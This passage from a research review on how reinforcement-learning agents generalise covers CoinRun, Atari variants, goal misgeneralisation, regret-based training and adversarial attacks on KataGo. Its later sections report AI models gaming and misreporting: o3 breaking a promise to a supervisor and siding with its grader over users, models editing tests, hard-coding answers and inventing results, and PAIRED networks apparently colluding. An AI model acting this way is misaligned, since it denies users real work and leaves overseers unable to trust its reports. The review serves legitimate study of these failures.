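| 64,000 | not tested | not tested | 98.6 | 97.7 |

A designer who compared only training scores for CoinRun would choose the agent trained on 100 levels, which fails on a third of new levels. The number of training levels needed for good performance on new levels depends on the task and the network. To solve about 98% of new levels, agents needed 16,000 training levels in CoinRun but 64,000 in the mazes. A smaller network trained on 4,000 CoinRun levels solved 90.2% of those levels and 78.4% of new ones.

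*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), from the same group, extended the test to 16 games, including CoinRun, in a benchmark called Procgen. The researchers found that agents needed up to 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In one experiment, they trained agents on levels in a fixed order, as in most Atari games. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

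Larger networks did better on new levels across the Procgen benchmark, but Pan and colleagues found that they often did more harm when the reward was flawed. The two results are compatible because extra capacity helps an agent pursue whatever the reward favours, on new levels as well as old ones.

Reserved levels come from the same generator as the training levels, so they can't show how an agent copes with a change that the generator never makes. For example, CoinRun always puts the coin at the far right, so a near-perfect score on 10,000 new levels doesn't show what the agent would do if the coin were somewhere else.

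### Simpler games that defeat trained agents

An agent's score may drop after a change only because the task has become harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making games easier or changing details that shouldn't matter. They used an expanded version of HackAtari, the set of modified Atari games in which agents failed to rescue the joey in Kangaroo. HackAtari changes a game by overwriting values in its memory while it runs.

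Testing agents on a modified version of Pong showed that most of them relied on the opponent's paddle. The computer opponent normally moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. In the modified version, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. This should make no difference to a player who watches the ball, but most agents went from winning easily to losing heavily. Maps of the parts of the screen that influenced an agent's choices had not revealed this reliance, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

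The researchers tested agents on 17 games, with one to four variations of each. The table gives scores before and after some of these changes for three algorithms: DQN, the deep Q-network from 2015; PPO, a widely used method that adjusts the policy directly; and IMPALA, designed to train on many machines at once.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
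| Boxing: the agent's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Freeway: all the cars are stationary | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks are aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Space Invaders: shields are 3 pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

For comparison, the researchers recruited about 130 people online (the paper gives both 128 and 134). Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. Scores rose sharply from the original to the variation in 11 games and noticeably in two more. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze, though less than the agents' scores did.

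IMPALA was a partial exception. Its average score across the variations stayed above that of expert human players, but it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games in the human study. The researchers suggest that its way of collecting data and updating the policy may have helped. Its network may also have helped, but this is hard to judge because the paper describes PPO's network as different from IMPALA's in the main text and similar to it in the appendix.

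Agents that receive a list of objects and their positions, or an image with the background removed, coped much better with changes of colour. When the boxer turned red, one agent's score fell only from 94 to 80. The object-based SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees, had the smallest drop in overall score of any agent, about 20%, and lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. But changes to how a game worked still greatly lowered most object-based agents' scores.

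The comparison with people is less straightforward than the paper's title suggests. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variations because most agents did worse on them and the researchers expected that people would not, so the results don't show how often a random change would make an agent do worse. People also already know what a car or a ball is, whereas each agent had seen only one game. But the agents had far more practice, with 200 million frames of training, or more than 900 hours of play.

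Some of the failures may not involve transfer. In an earlier and smaller study, Delfosse and colleagues also trained agents directly on the variations. An agent trained on the original Pong fell from 16.0 to −12.6 when the opponent stood still. An agent trained on that version scored 18.1, so the task was learnable and the first agent had learned the wrong cue. In Donkey Kong without barrels, agents scored zero even when trained on that version, because they never found the reward. This is a failure to explore, which more varied training levels alone would not fix.

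An agent can still play about as well as people after a large drop in its score. In the same study, human players averaged −13.7 on ordinary Pong and −12.2 on the modified version, so the agent's score fell from far above the human level to about that level. A designer who needs a certain level of performance should check the score after the change as well as the size of the drop.

### Why the best policy in training can be the wrong one to use

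Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that these failures come partly from the objective, and not only from inadequate networks or too little data. They imagine a robot that learns to feed the otters in a zoo by training in a limited number of zoos. It can look through the windows of the enclosures until it finds the otters, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map at the entrance. With enough practice it can read every training map perfectly, so it learns to use the map. If it then reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would have done better in new zoos by looking through the windows, although this was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

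Although the map shows where the otters are, and so in principle gives the robot everything it needs, the robot has seen too few maps to be sure how to read a new one. The location is therefore partly hidden from the robot, which should act as it would if the map were smudged.

The researchers demonstrated the problem with pictures of clothing. An agent guesses what a picture shows, loses 1 point for each wrong guess, and keeps guessing until it is right. In training, the best policy is to name the right label at once. On a new picture, an agent trained with DQN made its best guess and, if that was wrong, repeated it indefinitely. It had not learned to try other labels, because by the end of training its first guess was always right.

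Suppose a picture is a shirt with probability 0.6, a coat with probability 0.3 and a dress with probability 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that always guesses "shirt" has a 40% chance of losing 1 point on every guess for ever, a discounted total of 100 points, so it expects to lose 40. An agent that works through the labels in order of probability expects to lose only 0.5 points. An agent that can't remember its earlier guesses should choose at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and expects to lose about 1.6 points. All three agents would have scored the same in training.

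The general result is that the right objective for a new environment is

$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M|D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

Here $D$ is everything the agent has seen in training, $M$ is an environment that could be the real one given that evidence, and $J_M(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in $M$. The average weights more plausible environments more heavily. The policy that maximises it usually needs memory, because what happens early in an attempt helps the agent work out which environment it is in. Ordinary training maximises return in the training environments alone, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that the resulting policy can do arbitrarily worse on this average. Adding a fixed amount of randomness to the agent's choices can fail just as badly, since the right amount depends on how unsure the agent is in each situation.

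Nobody can calculate this average for a realistic task, so the researchers approximated it by training four policies on different random samples of the training levels and penalising each for disagreeing with a combination of all four. On four Procgen games with 200 training levels, their method clearly beat PPO on three and matched it on the fourth. With 50 training levels of the maze game, PPO's performance on new levels declined during training until it was worse than at the start, while the new method's did not. The researchers chose those four games because earlier work had found large gaps there, so the advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

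This argument fits neither side of the dispute over engineering and maximisation. The reward was correct, so rewriting it would not help. The proposed remedy still maximises average reward, but over the environments the agent might face rather than the ones it has already seen.

### Which remedies help, and by how much

More varied training is the fix with the best evidence. On CoinRun, increasing the number of training levels from 100 to 4,000 cut the failure rate on new levels from 33% to 4%. Adding levels takes little effort when a program generates them. Domain randomisation applies the same idea to robotics. Designers vary properties such as friction, mass and surface texture in the simulator so that the real world is more likely to fall within the training range, though they still have to guess what will vary.

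When the equations of motion are known, data from one training setting may be enough to estimate data for similar ones. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, adjust each recorded step to estimate what would have happened under slightly different conditions. Suppose a cart is moving at 2.0 metres per second after a step with friction at 0.10. If the equations imply that each extra 0.01 of friction lowers that speed by 0.03, the method adds a step to the data with friction at 0.12 and a final speed of 1.94 metres per second. They report generalisation comparable to that of domain randomisation. The bound on the error in the estimated returns grows with the square of the change in conditions. The method needs conditions that vary smoothly, so it does not work for changes such as a new maze layout.

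Altering the agent's observations is simpler. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels while covering parts of the screen with randomly coloured rectangles, and also tried several standard methods of discouraging overfitting. Each method helped, but combining three of them was only slightly better than using one. Making the agent's actions more random helped more. Zhang's agents had memorised their mazes despite such randomness, so it can narrow the gap between training and test performance but doesn't replace a test on new levels. The choice of network also made a large difference. After training on 500 levels, the larger network solved 80% of new levels and the smaller one 71%.

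A world model, which predicts the results of actions, can also fail when a game's layout changes, even if the rules stay the same. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, trained two kinds of model in one room of a simple building and tested their predictions in the other three. Models given the agent's coordinates and direction made larger errors in the new rooms, although moving forward had the same effect everywhere. Predictions stayed much more accurate when the models received the distances to nearby obstacles instead. The researchers call this an optimistic case because they chose distances knowing that a change of room would hardly affect them. Learned models did not discover such a description unaided. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, warns that a learned simulator can be badly wrong outside its training data, much as the imitation of Doom was when an agent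 learned to exploit it.

The remaining option is to let the agent adapt while in use. Within a single attempt, this can be as simple as remembering that its last guess was wrong. Continuing to train the policy after deployment is more ambitious and less reliable. Jeen gave agents trained on existing data another 250,000 steps of live experience, and none of the methods consistently improved on its starting performance. Mistakes during this period also have real consequences, so, as Chapman and colleagues point out, safety may rule out deploying an agent until it already performs well.

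### Opponents that look for weaknesses

Testing on random levels measures average performance, but the worst case matters when an opponent can search for weaknesses. An agent that is excellent on average can still have a very bad worst case. The clearest example is KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human player. Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned to lead KataGo into forming a ring of stones, which it then surrounded and captured because KataGo did not detect the danger in time.

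A Go program's strength depends partly on its number of visits, roughly how many positions it examines before each move. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 973 of 1,000 when KataGo used 4,096 visits. KataGo's developer then added positions from these attacks to the program's training. The original adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games against an updated version without search, and none of 400 at 600 visits. But after further training, the adversary could beat the updated version too, by moving the ring from a corner of the board to the side.

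In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues tested three defences for KataGo: training on hand-made positions, training against one new adversary after another, and using a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an adversary trained specifically against it. One such adversary won 90% of games after training with about a quarter of the computing power used to train the defended program.

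- **Training on hand-made positions.** On the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a new "gift" attack, which leads KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. After the developer trained KataGo on this attack as well, another ring attack still won 56% of games at 65,536 visits, as an earlier version of the study, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), reports.
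- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports that each new version of KataGo resisted every adversary it had met, including the original one. After nine rounds, a newly trained adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

These win rates are lower than the original 97%, but that figure came from a KataGo with much less search, so some of the improvement comes from search and some probably from the defences. The researchers think adversarial training makes attacks harder and may narrow their range. The result is still modest for a game with fixed rules and a defender much better than any person. A designer whose agent will face opponents should therefore test the final version with a new attack, because resistance to old attacks is weak evidence that the agent will resist new ones.

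### Do large pretrained models generalise better?

Most of the agents above started with random networks and trained on one game. A large language model has been trained on text about thousands of games, and it can use information from earlier in the same task. If its program fails, it can use the error message to try something else, which the agent guessing at pictures could not do. It is still unclear whether reinforcement learning on a narrow set of tasks preserves this flexibility.

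Two studies from 2025 suggest that reinforcement learning often generalises to new conditions, at least compared with training on correct examples. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained a model to follow street directions given as compass points, then tested it with directions such as left and right. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy under the new wording from about 81% to 92%, while training on correct examples cut it to about 1%. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues examined more than 20 models trained to reason and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had improved little at other tasks. But when they trained one model on mathematics alone, reinforcement learning also improved its performance in other subjects, while training on examples often reduced its general ability.

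The gains on the original problems in *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) also suggest that what a model learns can transfer. But the models in *Countdown-Code* (2026) carried their cheating over to new tasks, so better transfer helps only if the model has learned something worth transferring.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, was more pessimistic in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and compared them to a student who spends 10,000 hours on competitive programming and memorises every technique. A student who did well after 100 hours, he said, would probably have the better career. He also suspected that companies choose training tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would raise scores more than usefulness. Developers would then in effect be training on the test levels, a version of the mistake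 that CoinRun was built to expose.

ARC-AGI-3 directly tests part of this claim. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the same setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

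There is now strong evidence that such models can cope with unfamiliar games. Sutskever's comparison with the two students is harder to settle, because it concerns how much practice a model needs, and the scores don't measure the training behind them. The scores also don't show how much of the rise came from practice on similar games after the format became public. The models remain sensitive to the software through which they play. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100%, for example, depended heavily on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Anyone deploying an agent should test it on tasks written after its training ended, with the same software it will use once deployed.

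## Testing which goal the agent has learned

An agent that scores well on new levels is competent, but it may have learned the wrong goal. CoinRun always puts the coin at the far right, so an agent earns the full reward of 10 on every level whether it goes for the coin, runs right or heads for the end wall. The reward is correct, because the agent gets it only by touching the coin. But training strengthens whatever earned reward, so the agent may learn any of these three goals, and its score won't show which.

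### When the coin moves

In *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on the usual levels and then tested them on levels with the coin somewhere else. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The researchers then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. The effect is surprisingly strong, since an agent that ignores the coin in 2% of levels loses at most 0.2 from an average reward of 10. Shah's team repeated the experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization* and varied how far the coin could move. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level.

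Agents relied more heavily on other cues. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to guide a mouse through mazes with cheese in the top right corner. When the cheese was moved, the mouse still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position within a small region around the corner during training helped, but agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line after training, agents chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward was consistent with seeking either lines or yellow things, so this is a failure only if the designer wanted lines.

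Agents may learn a substitute goal because it is easier to recognise or comes up more often than the real one. In a game of keys and chests, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

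An agent can also create the new conditions itself. In a small grid world built by Shah's team, an agent gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned no points, but each one destroyed a monster on contact. One agent trained on 25-step attempts, during which monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields made sense. In a 200-step test, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step attempts had seen the world without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step attempts.

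### How to test for a wrong goal

These experiments suggest a procedure that a designer can apply to other agents:

1. List what coincides with the goal in training. This includes places, colours and directions, useful steps such as collecting keys, and conditions that never vary, such as the length of an attempt.

2. Build cases that separate each of these from the goal. It helps to leave everything else alone, so that the agent's skills still apply.

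3. Score competence and goal separately. Langosco and colleagues recorded a failure of competence when the agent died or got stuck, and a failure of goal when it reached the end without the coin. An average reward would have mixed the two.

4. Compare the agent with one that ignores the goal. An agent that only runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, and both teams estimated how often by making the coin invisible. Shah's agents earned nearly the same reward either way, so they had apparently ignored the coin. Langosco's missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so they may have been slightly drawn to it.

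5. Test other descriptions of the behaviour. To find out whether agents were running right or heading for the end wall, Langosco and colleagues let them pass through the wall. They kept going in all 114 cases. The training method also uses a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. Its predictions were highest just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there, so the critic had learned a different wrong goal from the policy's.

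Skill and goal need separate scores because the remedies differ. As Ngo, Chan and Mindermann point out in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), better predictions of how the world works would help an agent that has lost its skill. An agent with the wrong goal could use them to pursue that goal more effectively.

Deciding whether an agent is skilfully pursuing a goal usually takes judgement, but Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test. It compares how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were seeking some goal and if it were following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid, the path of an agent that went to the goal's old position was about 8 million times more probable under goal-seeking than under an arbitrary rule. An agent that got stuck had only a 7% chance of being goal-directed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.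 The definition also requires the agent to earn low reward, but, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, it doesn't formally define how low. A designer should therefore choose a threshold before running the test.

The procedure's larger weakness is that it covers only coincidences somebody has thought of. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead examines whether knowing how an agent was trained is enough to predict its behaviour in unfamiliar settings. The study used more than 100 training procedures and tested each on over 250 new environments.

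### Searching for levels that expose the goal

A program can also search for levels that reveal which goal the agent has learned. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tested this idea in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). In their main example, a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top left corner of a maze.

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 999 of every 1,000 training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner still gets the cheese in at least 99.9% of them, so it loses almost no reward by ignoring where the cheese is. Training is never perfect in practice, so it may stop with the mouse still running to the corner. This can provably happen whenever the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the shortfall in average reward that training tolerates.

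Their remedy uses regret, which is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own:

$$\text{regret}(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\theta) - V(\pi,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a level and $V(\pi,\theta)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ on it. The mouse that runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a regret of about 1 when it is somewhere else. Minimax-regret training aims for the policy whose largest regret is smallest, so rare mazes matter as much as common ones. Choosing the levels with the lowest scores would work less well, because many would be impossible. An impossible level has no regret, since no policy could do better on it.

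The simplest version repeats these steps:

1. Generate a batch of mazes from the usual mixture.
2. Let the agent play them, and estimate its regret on each.
3. Keep the mazes with the highest regret in a store.
4. Train the agent on mazes from the store, and update their regret.

While the mouse ignores the cheese, the store fills with mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. A more advanced version, ACCEL, also makes small changes to stored mazes and keeps the changed mazes with high regret. In theory, if training brings the largest regret to within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, the agent's average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mixture of the levels considered.

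The practical results were good but uneven. The table compares these methods with standard training on a fixed mixture of levels.

| Task | Wrong goal that usually works | Revealing levels that standard training needed | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% | All versions succeeded at 1%, and some at less |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% | Succeeded at lower shares |
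| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% | Depended on the estimate of regret |

With exact regret, ACCEL avoided the wrong goal on all three tasks even when only one training level in 100,000 was revealing. But calculating exact regret requires a program that can solve every level, and a designer who has one may not need to train an agent. The practical estimate uses the best return any attempt has achieved on the level so far. In keys and chests, agents seldom achieved a high return by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimate undervalued those levels and ACCEL did worse than standard training.

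*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes another problem. Suppose two mazes look identical to the agent, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. A correct turn earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, so the agent can do no better than guess, and its regret averages 1. If solving an ordinary maze earns only 0.9, regret there never exceeds 0.9. Training then keeps returning to the pair, where the agent can't improve, and neglects mazes it could learn to solve. The paper's method holds the agent's behaviour fixed on such levels and continues training on the rest.

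All of this also assumes that the designer can produce the revealing levels and that the reward is correct on them. When the usual mixture contained no revealing levels, ACCEL could still succeed, but only if its changes could create some.

### A regret-based method that its own networks gamed

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) describes an earlier method, PAIRED, which estimates regret by training a second agent. One network generates levels, and two others, the protagonist and the antagonist, play them. The estimated regret is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. If the antagonist scores 0.8 and the protagonist 0.3, the generator and the antagonist each receive a reward of 0.5, and the protagonist receives -0.5. The generator is therefore rewarded most for levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As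 the protagonist improves, the levels should become harder.

The developers also tried PAIRED on a simulated robot. The generator controlled the forces on the robot instead of designing a level, and could change the resistance of a joint during an attempt. According to Dharna and colleagues, it appeared to distinguish between the two agents, pushing harder against the protagonist and making the antagonist's task easier. This widened the gap in their scores, which earned both the generator and the antagonist more reward, but the protagonist didn't learn to control the robot.

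The researchers never fully worked out how the generator distinguished the agents. It may have identified the protagonist from the positions the robot reached, and the antagonist may have learned to return to positions that identified it. In standard PAIRED, the generator produces one level for both agents, so it cannot favour one of them in this way. The methods in the cheese experiments have no antagonist for the generator to collude with, but they need another way to estimate the best possible return.

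### Does the agent pursue the reward itself?

The wrong goals described so far have been things in the environment, such as a corner or a key, but an agent might also learn to pursue the reward itself. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the researcher Alex Turner challenged the common assumption that training to maximise reward must produce this goal.

Turner's argument starts from the fact that, during training, reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's ability to recognise rubbish and put it in the bin. The robot may later discover that the button produces the reward, but training has never strengthened any tendency to seek the button, so Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to seize it.

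Turner argues that when training selects agents that earn high reward, it favours agents that seek anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as agents that seek reward itself. If the goal is the only red object, for instance, training equally favours agents that seek red objects. The CoinRun agents fit this account, since they learned to run right and kept doing so when it earned them no reward.

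Bengio and colleagues draw a more worrying lesson from the coin example in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They list goal misgeneralisation as one way that maximising reward can produce an agent with harmful goals, and say that tampering with the reward can be seen as a case of it. The two views are compatible. A correct reward always coincides with success in training, so the reward itself belongs on the designer's list of possible wrong goals. Turner's argument shows that it does not automatically take priority over the others.

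How likely an agent is to pursue reward itself depends on the agent. Turner limited the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. According to the discussion thread *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagreed, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner also said that the essay had not analysed language models that begin reinforcement learning after other training, and acknowledged that a wide range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward. Both conditions now apply to the leading models. They have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning starts, and working out what the grader rewards can help with nearly every task.

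### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

When a grader rewards the right behaviour, a model that seeks the grader's approval acts the same as one that does what its user wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented articles and memos, which stated, for example, that OpenAI's automatic grader preferred single quotation marks in code and that users preferred double ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies the same programming tasks.

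If the first copy used single quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents had to present the two preferences as opposites because, in early trials with only one, models inferred that others shared it. The prompt did not state the preferences, since a model might recognise that as a test.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure correctly identified the grader and leadership versions. It also identified the user version on short Python tasks, but on three other evaluations that version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

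Researchers tested four versions of o3, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided more often with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law as training went on. Its choices between the other three changed much less. The rise was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the others.

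In a further test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late version was therefore honest mainly when it predicted that honesty would score well. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

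Training to hack also increased reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained two open models on programming tasks in which they learned to alter the tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other. The invented documents never mentioned altering tests, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than how to alter tests.

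These results are good evidence against extending Turner's argument to language models without qualification, but they don't show that o3 became a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. Such an agent would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Breaking the promise let o3 complete the task and get the reward, and the choice of quotation marks didn't affect whether the program worked. In one transcript that comes closer, a user asked for an odd number, but the model could see that a grader rewarded even ones, and it ignored the user. The researchers picked that transcript as a striking example, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Their measure also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses it to achieve something else.

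The upward trend comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on the invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways. For example, both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, perhaps because the documents mentioned honesty so often. Such side effects could distort the size of a gap, though they explain less well why it grew during training.

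### What a better reward can't correct

If an agent ignores the coin, the designer has to change the levels so that pursuing the wrong goal earns less reward. Changing only the rewards would not help on the original levels, because every agent that reached the end also got the coin. Raising the coin's value from 10 to 1,000 would reinforce running right as much as seeking the coin, and a penalty for reaching the end without the coin would never apply.

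Even this may fail against reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts its grader earns high reward in every new training situation too. If the grader is right, the model has no regret, so a search for high-regret levels won't expose it either. If the grader is wrong, the model earns more than one that does what the designer intended. A better grader removes that advantage, but the two models then earn equal reward.

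Evidence about the goal then has to come from outside the reward. Changing a model's beliefs is one way to get it. *Goal Misgeneralization* suggests two others. Researchers could examine a network's internal computations to see why it produces good behaviour, although a deceptive model might learn to mislead them. They could also train several models that all do well in training and ask a person whenever the models disagree. In the coin example, this would work only if at least one model had learned to go for the coin, and a system that required unanimous agreement might ask for help too often to be useful.

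## Measuring reward hacking in trained language models

The experiments on o3 were designed to find out why a model cheats. Anyone choosing a model to write software also needs to know how often it cheats, and published rates range from 0% to over 90%. Much of that variation comes from differences in the tasks, the instructions and what researchers count as cheating. Models receive no reward during these tests, so their cheating is not strictly reward hacking. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, treats this cheating as evidence of what the model learned to do for reward in training.

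### Tasks that only cheating can pass

One way to catch cheating is to give models tests they can't pass honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two programming benchmarks to contradict the written task. For example, the task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. They told models to follow the written task and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by breaking these instructions.

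With one altered test per task, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from real software projects but only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems. The models also had more tools on the real projects, so the kind of task may not explain the whole difference. Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also used subtler methods, such as returning an object that tests as equal to anything, or counting calls to a function so that it could return a different answer the second time.

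The method counts only successful cheating, so it can't distinguish failed attempts from honest work. It also can't show whether a model would cheat on a task it could do properly. In ordinary work, when a test conflicts with the description, the test is sometimes the better guide to what the customer wants. The prompt ruled out that reading, but a model may still have learned to follow tests over descriptions.

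### Tasks with a loophole

Other benchmarks let a model either solve the task honestly or cheat. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder with most of its tests and the script that ran them. The agents could read and edit every file in the folder. Clear cheating was rare on the 145 sound problems. OpenAI's Codex wrote expected answers directly into its program on 0.7% of them and Anthropic's Claude Code on 2.1%, while Google's Gemini CLI never did.

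The other nine problems had faulty tests that rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. The three agents hard-coded answers to four, three and two of these problems respectively. Nine problems is a very small sample, but the jump in hard-coding fits the results from *ImpossibleBench*, where honest solutions could not pass the tests either.

The rates also depend on what researchers count as reward hacking. On 20.7% of the sound problems, Claude Code submitted what Gabor and colleagues call a heuristic solution, such as a program that solves small cases and returns 0 for all large ones because 0 is usually right. They classed these as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. Counting them would raise Claude Code's rate from 2.1% to 22.8%.

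They compared three ways of detecting hacks, and each had faults:

- **Hidden tests** flagged some honest programs that were too slow or had missed an unusual case, and passed some heuristic ones. Checking only programs that passed the visible tests would also have missed agents that hard-coded a few answers and still failed.
- **Watching for edits to the test files** flagged Gemini for deleting the test script after it had solved the problem, apparently to tidy up.
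- **Language-model judges** agreed with human reviewers on nearly all the clear cases. But the reviewers had confirmed only 12 cases of hacking, and they did not read most of the programs that nothing had flagged.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave models longer tasks, such as searching logs or training a small prediction model, and recorded every command. In one run, o3 found a file of precomputed answers that the task had not mentioned and copied them in two steps, when doing the work takes about eight. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero identified that the checker looked only for three numbers and a file, so it made up the numbers and submitted an empty file. Inventing results is plainly cheating, but copying from a file left in the workspace is more debatable, since nobody had told the model not to read it.

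Across 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Because the samples were small, the true rate for the two Claude models could be as high as 1.3%. Exploits rose sharply when a task had five linked steps, because the fifth was the first whose result the agent could not check. Where models showed their reasoning, they openly justified 72% of their exploits, usually as a way to save time, so a monitor relying on that reasoning would have missed the other 28%.

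*BAITBENCH* (2026) reports a much higher rate. Its designers planted shortcuts in data-analysis tasks, and seven agents exploited them in 57.1% of runs, often after recognising that the result was invalid. The designers call this a lower bound on how often agents take such shortcuts when they are available. It is not an estimate of cheating in ordinary work, where loopholes may be rarer and harder to spot. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also plants loopholes, but a program can detect when an agent uses them, so no judge is needed. The program will miss hacks that use any other loophole.

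### Comparing visible and hidden tests

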